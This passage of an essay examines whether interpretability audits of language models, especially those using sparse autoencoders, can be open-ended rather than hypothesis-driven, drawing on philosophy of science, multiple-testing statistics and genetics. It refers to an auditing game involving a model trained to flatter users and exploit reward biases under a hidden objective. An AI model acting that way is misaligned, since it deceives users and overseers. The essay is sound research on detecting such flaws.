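*Main divisions of philosophy*, another set of teaching notes, summarises several of Hempel's objections. One is that nobody can collect all the facts. This is less of a problem for auditors than for most scientists, because auditors can record every activation on a given text exactly and repeat the measurement as often as they like, though they still have to choose the texts. His objection about relevance is harder to avoid. A fact is relevant only to some hypothesis, so a scientist needs a hypothesis before deciding which facts to gather. For instance, the flattering model's belief that the year was 2025 was irrelevant to its hidden objective, but would have been relevant to an auditor checking whether someone had added invented documents to the training data.

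Karl Popper made the same point in a passage reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise. He recalls opening a lecture to physics students in Vienna with the instruction, "Take pencil and paper; carefully observe, and write down what you have observed!" The students asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper concludes that observation needs an interest or a problem, and that describing what one has observed needs words for properties, which already sort things into similar and different. The instructions in the auditing game were more specific than Popper's, since they specified "concerning" behaviours. An SAE's dictionary is also a way of sorting texts into similar and different.

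Norwood Russell Hanson went further in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who believes the sun goes round the earth, sees the sun rise, while Kepler, who believes the earth turns, sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun. Hanson argued that theory affects what observers see as well as what they decide to write down. If he is right, two auditors who could inspect every feature in a dictionary might still see different things in the same list of texts.

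These arguments count against anyone who claims to audit a model without assumptions, but few advocates of open-ended methods claim that. Jiang and colleagues, for example, openly call their dictionary a hypothesis space. The fact that all audits assume something doesn't show that they differ only in degree, since methods can share a feature and still differ in kind. The claim that they differ only in degree also requires a scale on which both kinds of audit can be placed.

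### The cost of breadth

Statistics offers such a scale. In an invented example, an auditor compares two models and measures, for each feature, how much more often it is active in the first than in the second. Dividing this difference by its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, gives a number $z$. When there is no real difference, $z$ exceeds 1.64 5 per cent of the time. An auditor who decided in advance to test one feature can therefore report a difference whenever $z$ is above 1.64, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

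Suppose another auditor scans 65,536 features, the number in the dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used. With the same threshold, this auditor should expect about 3,277 false alarms if the models don't differ. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. This keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent, but it raises the threshold to 4.81.

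If one feature really differs between the models by 3 standard errors, its measured $z$ will scatter around 3. It will exceed 1.64 about 91 per cent of the time, but 4.81 only about 3.5 per cent of the time. These percentages are the test's power, or probability of detecting a real difference, at each threshold.

More data can restore the power. Four times as much data halves the standard error, so the same difference is twice as many standard errors. To be detected 80 per cent of the time, the difference has to be 2.49 standard errors for the planned test and 5.65 for the scan. The scan therefore needs roughly $(5.65/2.49)^2$, or about five, times as much data, which is a modest increase for testing 65,536 hypotheses instead of one.

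An auditor can also choose something in between. In a weighted correction, each feature $i$ receives a share $w_i$ of the total error rate $\alpha$, here 5 per cent. The auditor fixes the shares before looking at the data and reports feature $i$ if

$$p_i \le w_i\,\alpha, \qquad \text{where } w_i \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one measured. The risk of any false alarm is at most the sum of all the $w_i\,\alpha$, which is $\alpha$. An auditor can give larger shares to the features they suspect most and to flaws that would be especially harmful. The table shows four ways of dividing the 5 per cent, with power again for a true difference of 3 standard errors.

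| How the auditor divides the 5 per cent | Threshold for a favoured feature | Power for a favoured feature | Data for 80% power (planned test = 1) | Power for any other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to one feature | 1.64 | 91% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Half to one feature, half shared by the rest | 1.96 | 85% | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| Half shared by 100 features, half by the rest | 3.48 | 32% | 3.0 | 2.6% |
| Equal shares for all 65,536 | 4.81 (no feature favoured) | 3.5% | 5.2 | 3.5% |

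The targeted test is at the top of the table and the fully open-ended scan is at the bottom. An auditor could move from one to the other in arbitrarily small steps, and no single step would change the kind of investigation. Team 1 in the auditing game was somewhere in the middle, because its phrase "potentially concerning behaviors" favoured features related to AI misbehaviour over those related to, say, chemistry.

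The table also suggests that auditors have little reason to choose an extreme. Setting aside half of the 5 per cent for one suspected feature raises the power for that feature from 3.5 to 85 per cent, while lowering the power for every other feature only from 3.5 to 2.6 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction may exaggerate the drawback of scanning many features, because the auditor can follow the scan with a second test. Peng and colleagues argued that some errors are acceptable in a discovery tool but not in a detection tool, and the example supports this. If all the other features differ only by chance, the feature with the real difference is among the 200 highest-scoring ones about 60 per cent of the time. The auditor can then collect new responses and test only those 200, with a threshold of 3.48. With about twice as much new data as the original scan used, this second test has 80 per cent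 power. Breadth is therefore much less of a drawback when new responses are easy to obtain. But the auditor still has to choose the length of the shortlist, which can be anything from one feature to 65,536, so this too is a matter of degree.

### Little weight and no weight

The weak point of this view is the zero in the first row of the table. A feature with a small share of the 5 per cent is hard to detect, but the auditor can make up for this with more data. Even a feature with a billionth of the total would need only about nine times as much data as the planned test. If the share is zero, however, no amount of data is enough. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, prior odds of zero remain zero whatever the likelihood ratio. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving probability zero to anything that could possibly be true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea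 to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken.

An auditor who uses an SAE can't fully follow Lindley's advice, because the 65,536 shares cover only the features in the dictionary. A property outside the dictionary has no share. The auditor never decided to exclude it and may not know it is missing. An NLA is less restrictive, since it can in principle mention anything that English has words for. It still could not express what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a model relies on but people could not understand even with a good explanation. They don't claim to know whether models have such concepts, but say that interpretability would be in serious trouble if important ones were common.

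Giving a feature little weight can be almost the same in practice as giving it none. If the true difference is 3 standard errors, an auditor with a fixed amount of data would detect the feature with a billionth of the total weight only about once in 4,000 attempts. Exclusion is also not always complete, because a flaw without a feature of its own may still affect one that is in the dictionary. If it shifts that feature by half as many standard errors as it would have shifted its own, the auditor needs four times as much data to detect it, and will find it under the wrong name. This may be why, in the copy of the flattering model that Sheshadri and colleagues built, a feature for chemistry and other technical text was active when the model exploited a bias.

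A method that gives a flaw some weight differs in kind from one that gives it none, because only the first could reveal the flaw with enough data. An SAE with a feature for deception gives deception some weight and a probe for flattery gives it none, so for this flaw the advocates of open-ended methods are right that the two differ in kind. But even with 65,536 features, the SAE gives no weight to a flaw that leaves no trace in any single feature. The difference depends on the flaw as well as the method, so it can't divide audits in general into open-ended ones that need no hypothesis and targeted ones that do.

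The scale leaves out where the features came from, which advocates care about. A weighted correction treats 65,536 features the same way whether a person thought of them or an SAE learned them.

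## The case that the line falls between background theory and the hypothesis under test

A third view of open-ended auditing comes from the philosophy of experiment. On this view, every observation depends on theory, but scientists rely on some theories while testing others. A biologist who surveys a cell through a microscope relies on optics without testing it. By the same reasoning, an open-ended audit can be full of assumptions and still differ in kind from a targeted one, because the auditor isn't testing any particular claim about the model.

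### Exploratory experiments

In *Entering New Fields*, Steinle (1997) used the term "exploratory experimentation" for experiments that no specific theory drives. He thought them typical of periods when scientists have no theory of a subject, and perhaps not even the concepts to describe it. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, recount one of his examples, André-Marie Ampère's early work on electromagnetism. Scientists exploring this way vary many conditions systematically and look for stable rules and for concepts in which to state them.

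Richard Burian independently introduced the same term that year. He had studied the biologist Jean Brachet, who wanted to find out where DNA and related substances are in a cell and in what order they appear. Brachet checked several techniques against one another, so he could locate a substance without depending on a theory of what it was for.

*Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) gives the clearest account of the role theory plays, by comparing two studies of yeast. In the early 1980s, Lynna Hereford's group studied histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. The group knew that histone levels change as a cell prepares to divide, and suspected that levels of histone mRNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions for making a protein, change too. They measured the mRNA every few minutes and found that its levels did change. In about two decades of such work, biologists identified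 roughly 100 genes whose activity follows the cell cycle. In 1998, Paul Spellman's group used DNA microarrays, glass slides used to measure nearly all of a cell's mRNA at once, and found about 800 such genes from about 400,000 measurements.

Both groups relied on what Franklin calls the theoretical background, the general knowledge of molecular biology from which they knew mRNA was worth measuring. Only Hereford's group also had a local theory, meaning a theory about the particular object it was measuring. Spellman's group wanted a catalogue and was not focused on any particular gene. Franklin calls an experiment exploratory when it lacks a local theory. She notes that her biologists differ from Steinle's scientists, who lacked the general concepts as well.

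In her account, biologists took up exploration because it was efficient. Charles Darwin's son George reportedly recommended an occasional crazy experiment, such as blowing a trumpet at the tulips every morning. Most unguided experiments like this will find little if the instrument takes one measurement at a time, so a scientist needs a hypothesis to choose what to measure, but an instrument that takes thousands of measurements at once will probably find something. An SAE is of the second type, since one pass over a text gives the activity of every feature in the dictionary.

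Philosophers disagree about whether exploration excludes local theory. Colaço, in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, argues that it doesn't. In one of his examples, Yechiel Levkovitz's group stimulated the prefrontal cortex of depressed patients with magnetic pulses. The group tried four protocols with different coils and intensities, hoping to identify what makes the treatment work. They chose this part of the brain because they already had a theory about its relation to depression, but they had made no prediction to test. Colaço concludes that how a theory is used matters, and that it makes no difference whether the theory is local.

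The disagreement affects how to classify an audit that uses an SAE. The assumption that language models represent concepts as directions is about language models in general, so it is background theory. But a dictionary trained on the audited model's activations describes the parts of that one model, which makes it a local theory by Colaço's definition. If exploration excludes local theory, an auditor who relies on such a dictionary isn't exploring. Colaço would say the auditor is exploring, because the dictionary is only a means of finding something else. His account fits the auditing game better, since Team 1 used its dictionary to look for a flaw and had no interest in whether the dictionary was correct.

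Waters (2007), in *The Nature and Context of Exploratory Experimentation*, distinguishes theory-informed from theory-driven work. Exploratory experiments are usually informed by theory without being driven by it. But he also thinks the distinction has several dimensions, some of them continuous, which brings him close to the view that audits differ only in degree. Colaço accepts that there are intermediate cases, but denies that drawing on a local theory makes an experiment less exploratory.

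In particle physics, almost every experiment depends heavily on theory. Karaca (2012), in *The Strong and Weak Senses of Theory-Ladenness of Experimentation*, distinguishes a weak from a strong sense in which an experiment can be theory-laden, and sorts the field's theories into background theories, model theories and phenomenological models. This lets him classify a series of experiments at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center between 1967 and 1973 as exploratory. Physicists there scattered electrons off protons and discovered a regularity called scaling, which became a decisive step towards the modern theory of the strong force.

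In later work, Karaca defined an exploratory procedure as one that widens the range of results an experiment can have. His example, from the Large Hadron Collider, uses theory about the phenomena under study. Beauchemin and Staley find this definition either ambiguous or trivial. They argue that whether a procedure is exploratory depends on the aims of the inquiry it serves. The same is true of an SAE. An auditor can use the same SAE to explore, by listing the features that differ most between two models, or to run a targeted test, by looking up the feature for deception and checking whether it is active.

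### What a "hypothesis-free" genetic study assumes

Geneticists called genome-wide association studies hypothesis-free well before auditors of language models used the term. These studies look for variants that are more common in people with a disease than in people without it. Most of the variants are single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where people differ by one letter of DNA. A candidate-gene study, by contrast, tests a gene researchers already suspect.

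*Child Development and Molecular Genetics* uses "hypothesis-free" to mean that the method isn't limited to candidate genes, or to the coding regions of DNA, which specify proteins. This has been useful, because more than 80 per cent of the associations found with the method lie outside coding regions. A researcher who began with a list of suspected proteins would have had little reason to look there.

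The method still fixes a good deal in advance, starting with which SNPs to measure. Neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, so one can stand in for others nearby. As *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* explains, the method assumes that any SNP that contributes to the disease is either in the data or has a stand-in that is. This assumption is weaker for rare variants. *A genome-wide association study of breast and prostate cancer*, which used an early chip, kept 70,987 SNPs and dropped 38,062 because their less common version made up under 10 per cent of copies in the sample.

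A second assumption concerns how a variant acts. Researchers usually fit a separate regression for each SNP. For a disease, the standard form is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{disease})}{1-P(\text{disease})}=a+b\,g, \qquad g\in\{0,1,2\},$$

where $g$ is the number of copies of one version of the SNP that a person carries, $a$ is a constant, and $b$ is the effect of each copy. This model is additive, because the second copy adds as much as the first. Some variants are recessive instead, and have an effect only in people with two copies. If the version has frequency $p$ and people's two copies are independent, the squared correlation between $g$ and having two copies is

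$$r^2=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

To detect a recessive variant with a small effect, the additive test needs about $1/r^2$ times as many people as a test designed for recessive variants. That is three times as many when the variant's frequency is 20 per cent, and five and a half times as many when it is 10 per cent. So although the study names no gene in advance, it is much more likely to find a gene whose effect is additive than one whose effect is recessive.

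The researchers must also decide what counts as a case. For depression, they could count everyone who reports having had it or only people diagnosed in a clinical interview, and the two groups may differ genetically. Finally, they need a significance threshold. *The Architecture of Risk for Type 2 Diabetes* explains the usual one, 5 in 100 million, as 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction for a million independent tests. Like the scan of a whole SAE dictionary, a study with this threshold needs about five times as much data as a single planned test.

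Some researchers use the label far more loosely. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) call their approach hypothesis-free in *Association Between FoxO1, A2M, and TGF-β1, Environmental Factors, and Major Depressive Disorder*, although they tested the three candidate genes named in its title.

### Eighteen candidate genes for depression

Even if both types of study rest on assumptions, research on depression suggests that the difference between them matters in practice. *The Genetics of Major Depression* counted more than 1,500 search results for articles on genetic associations with depression by 2013, and almost 200 genes that researchers had tested. It lists meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, for 26 genes, seven of which had a significant association. If none of the 26 had any effect, chance alone would produce one or two significant associations, so seven looked promising.

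In 2019, Richard Border and others tested 18 of the most commonly studied candidate genes against several measures of depression. Three decades of studies had given these genes their reputation, but Border and his colleagues found little evidence that variants in them had any relationship with depression. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, itself a candidate-gene study that found no significant associations, describes their investigation as extensive and well powered.

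*Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, reports that large genome-wide studies have identified dozens to hundreds of places in the genome associated with depression, each with a very small effect. Biologists had chosen candidate genes for plausible reasons, such as a role in the brain's serotonin system, but those reasons were a poor guide to where the associations were. The genome-wide studies made assumptions about frequency and additivity, but these did not point to any particular gene.

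However, the two types of study differed in more than their hypotheses. *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era* attributes the problems of candidate-gene research partly to small samples and a lack of shared standards for analysis. Even a meta-analysis of one serotonin receptor gene pooled only 768 patients and 959 controls, and *The Genetics of Major Depression* puts its power at 6.2 per cent. Researchers could also try several outcomes and report only the one that worked.

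Scanning the whole genome did not help by itself either. In 2015, *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* concluded that genome-wide studies had also failed to identify clear variants for depression. They began to succeed when samples became large enough to detect very small effects. Border's investigation was a targeted test, and it gave a credible answer about 18 genes because it was done well. The open-ended approach added associations in places that nobody had listed as candidates.

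### Discovery and justification

The history of the candidate genes seems to support an old idea in the philosophy of science, that how a scientist arrives at a hypothesis has no bearing on whether it is true. Philosophers call the first matter discovery and the second justification. An SAE, a user's complaint or a dream might give an auditor the idea that a model flatters people. The auditor should then test the idea and judge it by the result, wherever it came from.

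The separation matters in practice because researchers widely accept that data which suggested a hypothesis cannot also confirm it. Feest and Devezer (2025) discuss this issue in psychology in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*. Suppose an auditor compares two identical models on 100 independent features and picks the one with the largest apparent difference. In an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level, that difference will be significant more than 99 per cent of the time on the same responses, but only 5 per cent of the time on new ones. In the language-switching case, the strongest evidence was independent in this way, because the researchers found the faulty training examples without relying on the NLA that had led them to look.

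*Exploratory Analysis and the Expected Value of Experimentation* adds that exploration can indicate how likely a particular test is to be informative, even when it provides little evidence about whether a hypothesis is true. For example, a single odd NLA description may be a good reason to spend a day searching the training data.

Feest and Devezer resist the view that only justification matters, which would let auditors stop arguing about whether a method is hypothesis-free and concentrate on the tests that follow. They say philosophers have long agreed that sharply separating discovery from justification is problematic, and that there are better and worse ways to explore. An Arctic expedition, for example, needs a plan and equipment. They also cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought a pattern in data worth attention only if there is a reasonable chance that it has an explanation,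 and estimating that chance already requires judgement about the subject. Tülu 3's habit of writing "hope" in answers to coding questions might have failed Good's test until someone found the formatting instruction behind it.

Discovery matters in audits for a further reason. A developer often wants to know whether a model has any serious flaws, and an auditor who finds none will report that. This conclusion depends on which hypotheses the auditor thought of, as well as on how well the auditor tested them. Border's investigation could show that 18 genes had little to do with depression, but it could not have shown that no gene did. The origin of a hypothesis therefore matters a great deal when an audit reports no flaws, though little when it reports one.

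### Open-ended about what?

The middle view has a weakness here, because background assumptions can settle a result without anyone testing them. Perovic (2011), in *Theory-Ladenness of Observation in the Experimental Context*, points out that the design of the apparatus and the detection process often limits what an experiment can find long before anyone analyses the data. Readers of an audit therefore need to know what its tools made easy or hard to find, as well as whether the auditor was testing a hypothesis.

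This suggests a criterion that refers to a question. A method is open-ended relative to a question if the parts of it that are fixed in advance do not favour one answer. In terms of probabilities, let the possible answers be $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and let

$$s_i=P(\text{the method reports } a_i \mid a_i \text{ is true}), \qquad e_i=P(\text{the method reports } a_i \mid a_i \text{ is false}).$$

The method is open-ended relative to the question if the $s_i$ are roughly equal to one another and so are the $e_i$. The $s_i$ must also be well above the $e_i$, since otherwise a method that never reports anything would qualify. Researchers could estimate these numbers by planting different flaws in copies of a model and counting how often the method finds each one.

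| Method | Fixed in advance | Open-ended relative to | Not open-ended relative to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome-wide association study | SNPs, additive model, case definition, threshold | Which of the common additive variants goes with the disease? | Is the variant common or rare, additive or recessive? |
| SAE comparison of two models | Dictionary, texts, ranking | Which feature in the dictionary differs? | Is the difference in one feature or in how many interact? |
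| Probe for flattery | Weights, threshold | On which topics does the model flatter? | Which flaw does the model have? |
| List of seed prompts | Situations, languages | What does the model do in these situations? | In which situations does it misbehave? |

By this standard, an SAE is open-ended about only some things. It doesn't favour any feature in its dictionary by name, though a difference in a rarely active feature takes more text to detect. The answer that several features interact over a long conversation has an $s_i$ near zero. Goodfire removed many harmful features from its dictionary, so an audit that uses that dictionary isn't open-ended about whether the most important difference between two models is harmful or harmless, even though no one involved was testing a hypothesis about harm.

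If the question is whether a model flatters its users, a probe with equally low error rates for "yes" and "no" favours neither answer, so the criterion would count a fair targeted test as open-ended. The criterion is therefore useful only for questions with many possible answers. A probe can also help with those questions. For example, an auditor could run a flattery probe over 10,000 conversations on varied topics to find out where flattery occurs, without having guessed the topic. This works only if the probe is equally accurate on all topics. A probe trained on praise for users' essays may miss agreement with users' politics, which would bias the audit towards essays as the answer.

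Seed prompts are the starting points an auditor gives to an auditing agent or directly to the model, such as a request for medical advice or an invitation to help cover up fraud. If the auditor reads the resulting conversations without a particular flaw in mind, the audit is open-ended about behaviour, but the choice of prompts still limits the circumstances it covers. For example, an audit that uses only English prompts can't reveal a flaw that appears only in Arabic. Drawing the prompts at random from real conversations would remove the auditor's preferences, but it would still favour flaws that appear often, just as a genome-wide study favours common variants over rare ones. A flaw that shows on one prompt in 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100 random prompts.

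These examples count against both of the other views. The SAE and the probe can each be open-ended or not, so calling a method hypothesis-free is not very informative unless the question is named. A single scale from targeted to open-ended doesn't describe them well either, since an audit can be open-ended about behaviour but not about language. A weaker version of the view that audits differ in degree still holds, because the $s_i$ are rarely exactly equal and someone has to decide how much inequality to accept.

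A sceptic can object that an auditor who asks "what is wrong here?" has already assumed that something is wrong, as the teams in the auditing game did, and must have some standard of what counts as wrong. An audit could then never be open-ended in the sense its advocates care about most.

One reply is that an auditor can first ask an open-ended question about what the model does, or how it differs from another model, and only afterwards apply a standard to decide which findings are flaws. Spellman's group similarly decided beforehand that a gene was interesting if its mRNA levels rose and fell with the cell cycle. The survey was still exploratory because this standard favoured no gene in particular.

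The reply works less well for audits than for yeast. Spellman's group could apply the same standard to every gene by calculation. No calculation identifies what is wrong with a language model, and there is usually too much output to describe it all before judging any of it, so the auditor's sense of what is wrong already affects which outputs get described. Unless the auditor writes that standard down, nobody else can check which answers it makes more likely.

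## How the choice of dictionary limits which flaws can appear

An auditor who uses an SAE has to choose its type, dictionary size and training text before looking at any features. Each choice affects which flaws can show up as a feature, even though none involves naming a flaw.

### What one feature can isolate

An SAE's encoder is the part that works out how active each feature is. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that the common types do this in two steps. The encoder first computes $v_i = w_i \cdot x + c_i$ for every feature $i$. It then replaces the list $v$ with the closest list in a permitted set $S$:

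$$f(x)=\arg\min_{\pi\in S}\lVert \pi-v\rVert_2^2 .$$

Mathematicians call this a projection onto $S$. In a ReLU SAE, $S$ contains every list without negative numbers. In a TopK SAE, the lists must also have at most $k$ entries above zero. A JumpReLU SAE, another common type, combines two projections, so it keeps a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold. If $v$ is $(3, 1, -2, 0.5)$, ReLU gives $(3, 1, 0, 0.5)$, JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.8 gives $(3, 1, 0, 0)$, and TopK with $k=1$ gives $(3, 0, 0, 0)$.

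With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature is active when the activation is on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose a model represents a request's sensitivity as a distance along one direction, with low sensitivity at 1, moderate at 2 and high at 3, and nothing else tells these requests apart. If the model lies only about moderately sensitive requests, no single feature can isolate them. A feature with its boundary at 1.5 is active on moderate and high sensitivity, and one facing the other way with its boundary at 2.5 is active on low and moderate sensitivity. An auditor could find the requests the model lies about by looking for those that activate both features, but would have to think of combining the two.

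TopK has a different limitation. If we ignore the offsets $c_i$, doubling an activation doubles every $v_i$ without changing their order, so the same $k$ features stay active. A TopK SAE can therefore distinguish concepts that point in different directions. In this example, however, the same features would be active on all three kinds of request, but more strongly on the sensitive ones. TopK also allows the same number of active features for every token, although some concepts take more features to describe than others.

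Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data in which clusters of points represented concepts. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, and at most 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. TopK features scored rather poorly on both. In another test, the clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

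Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE that measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points. Its best features scored 1 on both of the two-dimensional clusters and on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. On an image model, its best features matched the concepts more closely than those of the other types. None of the tests used a full-size language model, and the new design still assumes that distance separates concepts. The researchers recommend choosing an SAE to suit the way the model arranges its concepts. This is hard to do in an open-ended audit, because an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is is unlikely to know how the model arranges it.

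### A circle cut into pieces

Language models seem to arrange some properties on curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves or curved surfaces for days of the week, colours, temperatures and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's next-word probabilities also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

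The days make a simple example if we place them evenly on a circle of radius 1, with day $j$ at

$$p_j=\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\right).$$

If a feature's weights point towards Wednesday, the product $w\cdot x$ is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other four days. With an offset of −0.7, the feature is active only on Wednesday. Seven features like this cover the week. Each has a clear label, but none shows that the days form a cycle.

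An SAE could also use four directions (left, right, up and down) and describe each day with at most two of them. This dictionary and the one with seven single-day features can both rebuild every day exactly. The four directions need a total activity of $|\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|$ for a day at angle $\varphi$, which averages 1.27 over the week, while the single-day features need 1. An SAE that penalises total activity will therefore favour the single-day features.

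Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. Under such a penalty, adding a direction can lower the loss even when the existing directions already reconstruct the property perfectly. They also prove that splitting is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a property takes up $d$ dimensions, its activations have length $t$, and only $k$ features may be active on it at once, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the number of directions $N$ must satisfy

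$$N \ \ge\ C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a full circle with one active feature at a time, $d=2$ and $k=1$, so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many directions. With activities that can't be negative, an SAE needs 32 evenly spaced directions to keep the error within 10 per cent of the radius, and 315 to keep it within 1 per cent. If two features may be active together, three directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

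In the language model Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that the months form a ring too. Of the 77 SAE features chosen for their response to month names, the twelve that contributed most to the ring made up only 28 per cent of the activity. The researchers also trained an SAE whose units can each span several dimensions. Two of its units contributed most, and one of them held the whole ring in calendar order. In tests on GPT-2, this design reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately.

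Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found that none represented a curve with a compact group of features. Among the features that represented years, some were active on every tenth year, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. Several features often covered the same stretch of a curve. The SAEs reconstructed the activations well, so the curve was still there, but an auditor reading one feature at a time would not see it.

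A dictionary with one feature for each day of the week could hide a flaw completely. Suppose retraining shifts every day by one, so that the model now represents Monday the way it used to represent Tuesday. An auditor runs both versions on text that mentions each day equally often and counts how often each feature is active. The counts are identical, because each feature has lost one day and gained another. The auditor would have to compare the two models word by word to notice the shift.

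Bhalla and colleagues found a way to regroup some of the features that belong to the same curve. They estimated whether each pair of features is active together more or less often than expected given the rest of the dictionary. Features for neighbouring parts of a curve tend to exclude one another, and the method can use this pattern to group them. Without labelled examples, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a curve that the researchers had not been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call such grouping a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing and blur the pattern. The method would also miss the shifted days, since the seven features would still exclude one another in the same way.

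### Other seeds and other sizes

Even with the type of SAE fixed, the random numbers at the start of training affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and matched each feature with a partner in the other dictionary. They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

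SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features, compared with 42 per cent for SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M. The shared proportion fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activity were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used such ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90 per cent agreement.

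Some of the unshared features were more than noise. In one run, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. An auditor with the second dictionary might have no feature for those citations, and could likewise have none for a flaw. Training a few more SAEs would not necessarily fill such gaps. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

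Bhalla and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for some of the disagreement between features. If a property lies on a curve, two SAEs may divide the curve in different places and describe it equally well, so their features would differ even though neither dictionary had missed anything. This explanation would not help an auditor whose dictionary has no features for the property.

The size of the dictionary also matters. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They tested completeness by stitching features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, for example from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features into one of 768. Features that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure",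 tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

A larger dictionary has the opposite problem, in that it can learn combinations of features instead of the separate features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn these as six features and use two for a blue square, while a large one can learn all nine combinations and use only one. SAEs are trained to use few features at once, which favours the nine combinations. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. To check such results, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's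 parts and asked it which of five features the parts belonged to. It answered correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

A small dictionary may lack a feature for a flaw, while a large one may have features only for particular versions of it. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. In a targeted audit for flattery, for example, the auditor can check which dictionary has the best feature for it. An open-ended audit has no such test, so the auditor would have to read the output of several dictionaries.

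Two auditors may disagree even with identical dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable feature activities. Suppose a dictionary contains the direction $(1,0)$ for politics, $(0,1)$ for agreement, and $(0.71, 0.71)$ for flattering the user about politics. The activation $(1,1)$ is the sum of the politics and agreement directions, but it is also 1.41 times the flattery direction. A TopK SAE with $k=2$ can use either description with the same loss, so one auditor's output could list flattery while the other's lists two harmless features.

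To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues need a condition on the dictionary. Let $D$ be the table whose columns are the directions and $z$ a list of activities, so that $Dz$ is the activation they add up to. The condition is

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2\ \le\ \lVert Dz\rVert_2^2\ \le\ (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2$$

for a small $\delta$. It has to hold for every $z$ that uses only the features active on any two activations from the data. In the example, the two descriptions differ by $z=(1, 1, -1.41)$. Its squared length is 4, but $Dz$ is zero, so the condition fails.

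Two SAEs must nearly agree if the condition holds, the reconstruction error is low, and the data contain enough different combinations of features. In particular, any two features must sometimes occur apart. For instance, if flattery by a model always came with praise for an essay in the text used to train the SAE, training would do little to separate the two.

Nelson and colleagues conclude that the standard TopK SAE fails this test of agreement between runs. For Pythia-160M, the matched directions of two TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of features active on a given activation overlapped by only 40 per cent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that much of the older theory assumes how the data arose and derives from that when the true features can be recovered. An auditor can rely on such a guarantee only if the assumption holds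 for the model, and it is usually unknown whether it does.

### Readable labels from random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that accurate reconstructions and sensible labels can mislead an auditor who uses them to judge a dictionary. They first trained four types of SAE, each with a dictionary of exactly the right size, on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time.

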